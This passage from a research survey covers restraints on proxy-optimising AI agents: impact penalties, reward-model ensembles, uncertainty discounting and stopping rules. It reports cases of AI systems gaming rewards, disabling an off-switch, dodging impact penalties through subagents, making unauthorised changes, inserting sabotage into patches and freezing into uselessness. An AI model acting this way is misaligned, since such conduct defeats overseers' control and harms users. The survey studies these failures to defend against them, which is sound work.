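and the agent maximises

P − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division gives λ roughly the same meaning whatever units the auxiliary goals use. Turner and colleagues expect designers to find and correct mistakes in the proxy, so they want an agent that hasn't already destroyed what the corrected goal will need.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while AUP also penalises gains. If somebody is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch lets it achieve more than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

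### A worked example

In an invented example, old records slow down the support agent's searches. The agent can archive them, which it can reverse in one step, or delete them permanently. One auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the records are in the live database, and the other gives 1 point for each step they are not. With γ = 0.9, a point on every step from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, or 9 if the first step earns no point.

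| Action | Value for "records live" | Value for "records not live" | Penalty | Penalty after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | 9 | 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2/19 = 0.11 |
| Delete | 0 | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 11/19 = 0.58 |

Archiving the records delays the first goal by one step, because an agent pursuing that goal would restore them straight away. Deleting them makes the first goal impossible. If archiving earns a one-off reward of 0.3 for faster searches and deleting earns 0.5, then with λ = 1 archiving scores about 0.19 and deleting about −0.08, so the agent archives the records. It deletes them if λ is below about 0.42 and does nothing if λ is above 2.85.

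*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a general result that explains why the penalty for archiving is low. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and a goal's reward is between 0 and 1 per step, the goal's value in the two states differs by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). For k = 1 this bound is 1, which is exactly the penalty for archiving on each goal before scaling. The distinction between archiving and deleting is sharper when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.99, the scaled penalty is about 0.01 for archiving and 0.51 for deleting.

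### Why random goals can help

Both auxiliary goals in the example concern the records, so to choose them the firm would have had to suspect that the records were at risk. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues instead generated goals by assigning a random reward to every state of a small simulated world. These goals contain no information about what the designers want, but they still discouraged harmful actions.

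An example shows how this can work. Suppose a patient agent can bring a room into any of nine arrangements and keep it there, and some action would make five of them impossible. The best arrangement for a random goal is among those five with probability 5/9, in which case the action lowers the value of that goal. With five random goals, the chance that all their best arrangements remain possible is (4/9)⁵, or under 2%. In the simulation where a crate can get stuck in a corner, five random goals were enough.

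The same reasoning shows the limits of random goals. If an action rules out only one arrangement in a thousand, there is a 99.5% chance that the best arrangement for each of five random goals is still available, even if the lost arrangement is the one the designers cared about. Random goals therefore help only when the harm damages something that the true objective shares with many other goals. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot, where broken machinery would hinder the making of nearly any product. They suspect that for this reason the best attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together.

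A penalty based on changes in an agent's abilities can miss some harms. If the support agent emails one customer's details to another, it can still do almost everything it could do before, so the penalty may hardly change. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that distant effects might not show up in the auxiliary values either.

### Tests in simulated worlds

*Conservative Agency* tests several versions of the penalty in five small gridworlds, each designed to expose one failure. In the first, an agent heading for a goal can push a crate into a corner, and in the second it can bump into a person. In the third, it can disable its off-switch. The fourth tests whether the agent puts a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, and the fifth tests whether it stops a pallet that is on its way to somebody else. All the penalised agents in the table had perfect models of their worlds,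 and the AUP agents used 30 random goals.

| | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase (offsetting) | Pallet (interference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
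| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The choice of baseline seems to matter more than whether the penalty is defined over states or goals. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. A model-free version of AUP failed the off-switch test because comparing single steps missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

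These worlds have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. The agent earns points by building some patterns or removing others. It earns nothing for green patterns, but they are fragile, and a small disturbance can spread. The side-effect score compares the green cells after the agent has finished with how they would have looked without it.

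Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels where only the agent caused changes, a moderate penalty cut damage to green patterns from 35% of the possible maximum to 21%, while the share of building work completed fell from 48% to 42%. Other levels contained spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. There, penalised agents interfered by destroying the new growth to restore the original scene. In the removal task, disturbance to the yellow patterns rose from 9%, about the level of measurement noise, to 91%.

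Turner and colleagues then applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. A network learned to compress the agent's view into one number, and the goal was to make that number large. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
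| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% of the unpenalised agent's | 39% |

AUP's advantage was clearest near the spawners, where an agent with the starting-state penalty usually earned no reward. On the removal task and the building task with more green cells, agents with the starting-state penalty did less damage than AUP agents but also earned less reward.

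It isn't clear that AUP worked for the reason given in its theory. More auxiliary goals should protect more options, yet four or eight goals did worse than one, perhaps because the agent learned their values badly. The penalised agent also learned its main task faster in some cases, so the penalty may have acted partly as a training aid. The size of the effect varied too. On fresh sets of levels for the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that a penalty could reduce damage without anyone telling the agent that green cells mattered.

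### Agents that do nothing

With a stepwise baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so an agent with a high enough λ will stand still. In the gridworlds, this happened whenever λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1, and the net reward was 1 − λ. SafeLife agents also stopped moving when the penalty was too strong. On navigation levels, even a mild starting-state penalty cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage to the green patterns.

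Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safer than starting low, but it succeeds only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful. It succeeds in the records example, where archiving becomes worthwhile when λ falls to 2.85 and the agent doesn't prefer deletion until λ falls to 0.42. If the useful action had been irreversible, as with the omelette, lowering λ might have allowed a harmful action with a smaller penalty first. For SafeLife, the researchers raised λ gradually during training so that the agent learned its task before the penalty became large.

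In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi avoids the trade-off by ranking a form of AUP above the task reward in a list of five objectives, so no amount of task reward can compensate for more impact. The agent's usefulness will depend on how often it has useful actions available that the measure counts as harmless.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. If an agent driving a car along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee also spills in the baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley worry, more seriously, that the agent might take its hands off the wheel because this seems least disruptive. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but designers would have to choose a default like that separately for each kind of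 task, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents already cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change that the user hadn't authorised, such as commenting on a linked internal ticket as well as answering a customer's email. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Ambiguous requests led to unauthorised changes most often, in 38.8% of runs, even though the models had instructions to ask when unsure.

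The benchmark lists the permitted changes for each task and counts any other change as a side effect. Such a list is much easier to write than a list of everything forbidden, at least when the task is to answer one email. The benchmark didn't test an impact penalty. A policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed by 13–17 percentage points.

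Tests of impact penalties on language-model agents are still scarce. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker language models. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for an action and a₀ is a cautious default action, the agent maximises

P − λ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

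and λ changes during use like a Lagrange multiplier, except that the limit is a target rate of observed violations while the penalty applies to the overseers' scores. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate stays at or below the target, provided that the default action is harmless and the overseers score every other action differently from it.

The method was tested on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records unethical choices such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty and similar concerns. The default was the option with the fewest violations. The table shows averages from ten runs of one game.

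| | Steps with avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target nearly halved the violations without reducing the agent's reward. With the strictest target, the agent earned only slightly more reward than it would have by always choosing the default. In a second test, on software repairs, some of the agent's patches contained deliberate sabotage. A 5% target held the share of sabotaged patches to 5.0%, compared with 55.0% without a penalty, but the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%. Always choosing the least thorough patch would have solved 12.0%.

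This is good evidence that the method can keep violations at a chosen rate, but weaker evidence for penalising change in general. The overseers in the games scored particular ethical concerns, and the method needed a report of violations after each step. Another language model counted them, and its counts also determined the default. A designer with counts that good could penalise the violations directly. The formula also uses absolute differences, so an option that all five overseers rate two points better than the default gets the same penalty as one they all rate two points worse.

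### Acting through another agent

In AUP, Qᵢ is what the agent itself could achieve if it switched to auxiliary goal i. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, objects that this leaves out what other agents could achieve, including any that the first agent creates. Suppose the support agent would incur a large penalty for gaining control of the firm's payment system, because that would make many auxiliary goals easier. If a second program that doesn't take orders from the support agent has control instead, the support agent's own abilities haven't changed, so the penalty doesn't include the second program's power.

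Even without the second program, the agent can reduce the penalty by giving up some of its own options, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. A rule meant to limit what the agent is able to do then limits only what it does.

Armstrong concludes that this mostly prevents AUP from stopping an agent from gaining power. Relative reachability works better in his examples because it penalises the agent for losing the ability to reach states, and creating another agent doesn't remove that penalty.

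An obvious fix is to count the abilities of everything the agent creates, but designers would first have to define what counts as an agent. Armstrong compares a program that can follow only one course to a rolling boulder. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve with a different goal, and it is hard to say why the program should be different. A reader of his post considered dropping the comparison with inaction instead, but worried that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, since the formula doesn't distinguish people from programs the agent has made.

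## Doubt about the proxy as a restraint

Designers can use uncertainty about the proxy as the secondary signal, by estimating how reliable the proxy's score is for each option and lowering the scores they trust least. Ideally, the agent would still make large changes where good evidence supports the proxy, and would avoid options that the proxy can't score reliably. An impact penalty, by contrast, treats a change the same way whether or not the proxy's score for it is accurate.

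### The optimiser's curse

Uncertainty in a proxy leads to disappointment even when the proxy is right on average. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each contains a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this example and named the problem, and the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes the example. With a hundred such options, the expected disappointment would be about 2.5.

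The curse also favours options with noisy estimates. In an example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate is a losing one about 90% of the time.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the average value of such options, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. The ten actions are worth −$5 on average, with a standard deviation of $15. If their values followed a normal distribution, a precise estimate of $12 would fall only to about $11.70, while a noisy estimate of $100 would fall to about −$2.70, so the agent would choose the good action.

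Companies face the same problem when they test changes to their products and launch the ones that seem to work best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use a correction of this kind at Meta that shrinks each experiment's estimate by a different amount. The variation matters if the aim is to choose better, because shrinking every estimate by the same proportion towards the same average makes the forecasts more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it wouldn't restrain an agent.

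### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

Suppose the support agent has two possible replies to a customer. Reply A has a proxy score of 10 and an uncertainty of 6, and reply B has a score of 8 and an uncertainty of 1. A plain maximiser sends A. If the firm subtracts one point for each unit of uncertainty, A scores 4 and B scores 7, so the agent sends B. It would send B with any penalty above 0.4 points per unit.

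The Bayesian correction can give the same answer. If replies are usually worth 0, with a standard deviation of 5, and the uncertainties are standard deviations too, the corrected scores are about 4.1 for A and 7.7 for B. But if replies are usually worth 9, with the same spread, the corrected scores are about 9.4 and 8.0, and A is the better choice. Uncertainty is a reason to move a score towards the usual value, whether that is up or down. A flat subtraction also gives up some expected value to avoid bad surprises, which makes sense when a bad reply hurts the firm more than an equally surprising good one helps it.

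### Why knowing that the proxy is wrong may change nothing

An agent that simply maximises expected value may ignore its doubts altogether. Stuart Armstrong shows why in *All I know is Goodhart*, a forum post about an agent that knows its proxy P but not the true objective T. Call the error W, so that T = P + W. His argument has five steps:

1. The agent's beliefs about W are symmetric, so that for every possible error it considers the exact opposite error equally likely.
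2. The errors therefore cancel when the agent averages over them, and the expected true value of any policy equals its proxy score. The agent maximises P, as it would have done without any doubt.
3. Now the designers add one fact, which is that maximising the proxy does more harm than good. Some default policy D has a higher true value than M, the policy that maximises P.
4. Because T = P + W, this means that W(D) − W(M) is greater than P(M) − P(D). The right-hand side can't be negative, since M has the highest proxy score.
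5. If an error W meets this condition, its opposite does not. The remaining errors no longer cancel, so the agent maximises P plus an average correction instead of P alone.

Armstrong's example is a nail factory whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the default policy makes 100 pieces, all of them nails, while the maximising policy makes 1,000 pieces, of which 50 are nails. The proxy's error for the second policy is −950. With symmetric beliefs, the agent considers an error of +950 just as likely, which would make the output worth 1,950. The average of 50 and 1,950 is 1,000, the same as the proxy's value. The fact added in step 3 requires the error to fall by more than 900 between the default policy and the maximising one, which rules out the +950.

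The same reasoning applies to the two replies. If 10 and 8 are the expected true values after the agent has considered everything it knows, reply A is better on average, however uncertain the agent is. This doesn't contradict Smith and Winkler. In their model, estimation errors are symmetric before anyone sees the estimates, but an unusually high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Armstrong's agent has symmetric beliefs even after seeing the score.

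The fact in step 3 is information about the goal, because optimising a proxy doesn't always turn out badly. *The reverse Goodhart problem* considers someone who wants the highest total welfare but maximises the welfare of the worst off. Total welfare, the true objective, can then grow faster than the proxy.

Readers of Armstrong's post raised several objections. One was that the added fact compares only two policies. If the support firm's agent learns that closing every ticket unread is worse than the default, it can close all but one unread. The designers could tell the agent that every policy with a very high proxy score is worse than the default, but that may only be a complicated way of telling it to stop at "good enough". A participant in the discussion conceded in reply, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

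Another reader gave an example in which the true objective is x + 2y and the proxy is x alone. x and y draw on the same resources and can't exceed 20 in total. If x starts at 2 and y at 10, raising x to 10 increases the true value from 22 to 30, but raising x to 20 reduces y to zero and the true value to 20. An agent could know that its proxy omits exactly one quantity and still not know when to stop, because that depends on the resource limit. It shouldn't raise x at all if the resources are already in full use, but should keep raising it indefinitely if they are unlimited.

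Others asked where the beliefs about W would come from, since designers can't calculate the difference between a proxy and something they can't measure. This seems to me the most damaging objection in practice, because someone has to establish even the default policy's advantage in step 3.

### Spreading belief over many objectives

Designers could give the agent a range of possible objectives, each with a probability, and have it maximise their weighted average. Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that this may not be much safer, because an average of imperfect proxies is another imperfect proxy. The agent can completely neglect an objective with a probability below one half if doing so improves its score on all the others.

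Suppose an agent gives the true objective a probability of 40% and a mistaken one 60%, and has ten units of effort to divide between them. If every unit is worth the same, spending all ten on the mistaken objective has an expected value of 6, while an even split has 5, so the agent spends nothing on the true objective. Armstrong replied that this result depends on value increasing linearly with effort. If the value of each objective is instead the square root of the effort spent on it, the best division gives the true objective about 3.1 units. Diminishing returns restrain the agent here, but only because the designers knew about them and built them in.

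Demski also worries that the true objective may not be on the list. *AISC team report* adds that the best-looking actions tend to be ones for which designers have little data on true value, so the agent must rely heavily on its initial assumptions about the proxy's errors.

### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, developers usually estimate this uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of data. The more the models' scores vary, the higher the estimated uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes this as the predominant approach. To save computing power, some developers share one large network between the models and train only a small final part for each.

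Suppose three reward models score one answer 9, 9 and 3, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first answer has the higher average, 7 against 6. Worst-case scoring uses only the lowest score, so the second answer wins by 6 to 3. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives the same two scores, since the variances are 8 and 0. Liu and colleagues' training against the worst correlated objective is similarly pessimistic but doesn't use an ensemble.

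Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization*, tested both rules in the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues and found that they reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or herding?*, also found a benefit, particularly when the ensemble members already differed before being trained to predict preferences. But the language models still exploited errors that every member shared. For example, an answer that all three reward models wrongly score at 9 has a worst-case score of 9 and a variance of zero.

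### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the score by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The agent has five estimators of each action's value, with average μ and standard deviation σₘ. Three simulated annotators also rate the reward, and their ratings have standard deviation σₕ. With the settings in the experiments, the agent chooses the action with the highest

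μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

With a total uncertainty of 6 for reply A and 1 for reply B, this gives about 1.4 and 4, so B wins again. If the scores are negative, however, the formula raises them as uncertainty grows. A score of −10 with an uncertainty of 6 becomes about −1.4, while a score of −8 with an uncertainty of 1 becomes −4, so the lower and less certain score wins.

In the main test, an agent moves around a small grid. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, while each visit to a trap square earns 4 points but damages the true objective. Singha compared versions of the agent on the smallest grid:

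| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 16.2 |
| Measures both uncertainties but doesn't discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for estimators' disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty had little effect until the agent acted on it. But Singha had made one annotator noisier at the traps (standard deviation 1.0) than elsewhere (0.2), so the annotators' disagreement partly revealed where the traps were. Real annotators may agree about a trap because they all make the same mistake.

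The agent also seems to have avoided the traps without reaching the goal. In a comparison on a larger grid, discounting cut trap visits over 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274, and the average reward per episode was 1.23. At 4 points each, 2.74 trap visits per episode are worth about 11 points, and the penalty for moving can't exceed 8. The average should therefore be at least about 3, even if the agent never reached the goal. Elsewhere in the paper, Singha gives 141 and 10 trap visits for a grid of the same size, without explaining the difference.

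### Checking the direction of each update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) estimates doubt from a single reward model. In the type of training it uses, the language model writes several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If an error in the reward model flips the sign of a bad answer's advantage from negative to positive, training makes that answer more likely.

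Their method calculates how far the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to move before the sign flipped:

radius = |advantage| / distance

where the distance is how far the answer's internal features lie from the group's average. Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε sets the level of caution. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.6, at distances of 2 and 12. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first keeps two-thirds of its weight, while the second gets a weight of −1, so training pushes against it.

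Ono and colleagues used a stronger model as the true judge. The table shows how often this judge rated the trained model's answer above a human-written reference answer. The ensemble consisted of three smaller reward models, with a penalty for disagreement.

| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble | Sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
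| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all four summary tasks. Its members were smaller to keep the total size equal, but larger ones didn't help with Pythia 1B. The sign method beat ordinary training in five of the six cases. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a rival method that changes how the reward model learns reached 78.3%.

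These results depend on some access to the true objective, since the researchers chose every method's settings by the true judge's win rate. The sign method also needed a penalty on distance from the starting model. When the researchers made that penalty very weak, the true score collapsed with or without the sign method.

The radius did help identify real errors, since answers with a larger radius were more likely to have an advantage whose sign matched the one the true judge would give. But the radius measures how easily a small change to the reward model would flip that sign, so a large, stable error can look safe. If a reward model strongly overrates long answers, for example, their advantage is large, which increases the radius.

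### When agreement means little

Disagreement is most useful when the members of an ensemble make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. For J judges with independent individual errors,

variance of the average's error = shared variance + individual variance / J

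expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

The second formula omits the shared variance. Two hypothetical panels of five judges illustrate the effect this can have. Every judge in both panels has the same total error variance of 5.

| | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judges | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
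| Varied judges | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A penalty for disagreement would be five times as large for the varied panel, even though its average is much more accurate. Disagreement can still help to compare options within one panel if the judges disagree most about the options they misjudge most. But this isn't guaranteed, and Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving which found that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to a language reward model's actual errors.

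Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If the average correlation is ρ, then J judges are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab also had five judges choose among 32 answers that a small language model wrote to each of 120 school maths problems. Only 44 problems had a correct answer among the 32. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 9 problems, and the plain average of all five did so for 12. Worst-case scoring and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 13. With so few correct answers, the test can't show that these two pessimistic methods beat averaging. Using several judges did reduce how much the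 winning answer's score overstated its quality.

No calculation on the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates replies containing an apology by two points, the scores are the same as if an apology were really worth two points more and the judges were right. More learning doesn't necessarily help, because the AI may doubt only what its definition of human values implies, not whether the definition is correct. Arbital describes an AI whose designers define human values as whatever human brains most want. At first the AI is unsure what that is, so it pays attention when people object. After studying brains in detail, it becomes certain that the answer is heroin and no longer treats objections as evidence.

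Finding an error shared by all the judges requires a measurement from outside the panel, but noise in that measurement looks just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing the panel with two outside measurements solves this problem, provided their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. Such pairs may be hard to find. On open-ended prompts, the scores of two outside judges had a correlation of −0.21. On the maths problems, where one of the two measurements was the correct answer, 80 problems were too few to give a useful limit on the panel's error. Afrin and Shihab estimate they would have needed about 100,000 pairs of answers.

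## How much of the true objective must be observed

Most of the restraints described so far work without showing the agent its true objective, but someone still has to observe part of it. Designers may need true scores to estimate how good the proxy is, to choose a penalty rate or to know when to stop. The table sorts the methods by how often designers can see the true objective and lists the other knowledge each method relies on.

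| When designers see the true objective | Method | What they also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Side-effect penalties | that doing nothing is harmless, and when to stop lowering the penalty rate |
| Never | Ensembles of reward models | that the models make different mistakes |
| Only on trusted behaviour | Quantilizers | how much harm the trusted policy does on average |
| Only on trusted behaviour | Chi-squared penalties and worst-case training | the correlation between proxy and true reward |
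| In occasional samples | Limits set at proxy points | true scores at many different settings |
| In occasional samples | Caps on the hacking part of a reward | a few hundred recognised hacks |
| After a delay | Limits on complaints | that complaints arrive before much harm is done |
| After a delay | Overseers with an adjustable penalty rate | how many violations each step caused |
| Always | A signal that measures the gap exactly | every way in which the proxy can go wrong |

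Holmström's employer also belongs in the last row, since she sees her own payoff and asks only whether a further signal is informative. In practice, the methods in the upper rows have relied on the true objective more than the table suggests. Laidlaw's and Ono's teams used true scores to choose the settings when they tested distance penalties and ensembles.

### Rewards that nobody can check

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* whether an agent can work out the true reward when its only evidence is a reward signal that may be wrong. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They call the reward in such a state corrupt.

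No agent can be guaranteed to do well without some assumption about the errors in its observed rewards. The proof takes rewards between 0 and 1 and pairs any world with a mirror world, where a state truly worth 0.8 is worth 0.2 instead, and the errors differ so that every observed reward stays the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. Its average true rewards in them add up to 1, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. A robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes is therefore no safer than one that stays, because for all it knows the cake reward is corrupt and the shower reward is correct.

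Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds with at most two corrupt states in which an agent that knows about the corruption, and reasons about it correctly, still settles in nearly the worst state. With 100 risky states, it can lose 99% of the available reward. The agent observes a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other evidence to show when the observed reward is too high.

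Cross-checking between states solves this. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, and knows that at most one of the two rooms gives unreliable readings. If it can read each room's reward only from inside that room, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If it can read both rewards from either room, and the readings agree, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other answer would make both rooms unreliable. If the readings disagree, the robot needs a majority, which takes three observation points when one may be unreliable. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from one place known to be reliable or from more than twice as many places as can be corrupt.

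The support firm does something similar when an employee phones a customer whose ticket the agent marked as resolved. But the method assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, as with a wet sensor, rather than on what it is observing. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that every observer shares, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that systematic human errors probably need different assumptions.

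### Stopping when the proxy's error could matter

Designers who can put an upper bound on the proxy's error can calculate a safe point to stop optimising the proxy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measure this error as θ, the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true objective rise fastest.

The occupancy measures that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside it and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true score as long as θ, the angle between the proxy's direction and the true objective's, is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue in the same direction, so it follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy most, which may lower the true score.

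A walk in two dimensions works the same way. A woman walks north because she has heard that her destination is roughly that way, but it lies 40° east of north. She comes to a wall and follows it 60° west of north. Each metre along the wall takes her half a metre further north but 0.17 metres backwards, measured along the direction of her destination.

Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its initial rate. For θ = 40°, that threshold is 0.64 times the initial rate. The walker would gain at only 0.5 times the initial rate along the wall, so she stops when she reaches it. The rule works because the destination could be up to 40° off north, so a path that has turned more than 50° away from north could be more than 90° away from the destination. Each turn in the path reduces the proxy's gain per unit of distance, so it is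 enough to find the first point where the gain is too low.

They tested the rule in small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards. The true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and never fell with it, as the proof guarantees when the angle is correct. But the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, with smaller losses when the angle was small. It loses reward because it protects against the worst possibility, even though about four in five experiments had no fall to prevent. In the walker example, the destination could equally have been 40° west of north, in which case each metre along the wall would have brought her 0.94 metres closer.

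If the designers assume too small an angle, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The angle is also harder to estimate than the correlation used in *Correlated Proxies*, because that correlation concerns only what the trusted policy does, while θ compares the two rewards across all states and actions, including untried ones. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the process that produced the reward model. They also suggest a less wasteful use of the rule, in which designers collect more information about the true reward at the stopping point and then continue optimising.

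### What happens to the qualities left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a proxy that is correct about everything it includes but leaves something out. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, all of which draw on shared resources, but the designers can tell the agent about only some of these attributes.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. With invented starting values, optimising the proxy has these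 effects:

| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the agent could convert anything left into revenue. That minimum may be tolerable, but they also show that the harm can be unlimited. The main condition for this is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less, or uses up more attention, than the one before. The condition fails if two attributes are perfect substitutes, since an agent could then trade one for the other indefinitely without making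 anyone worse off. If the condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually pushes the total value below any given level, whichever algorithm the agent uses.

One remedy is to make the agent hold constant every attribute that the proxy omits, so that any gain on the proxy is also a gain on the true objective. But the agent would have to recognise and control attributes that nobody has told it about. Side-effect penalties only approximate this remedy.

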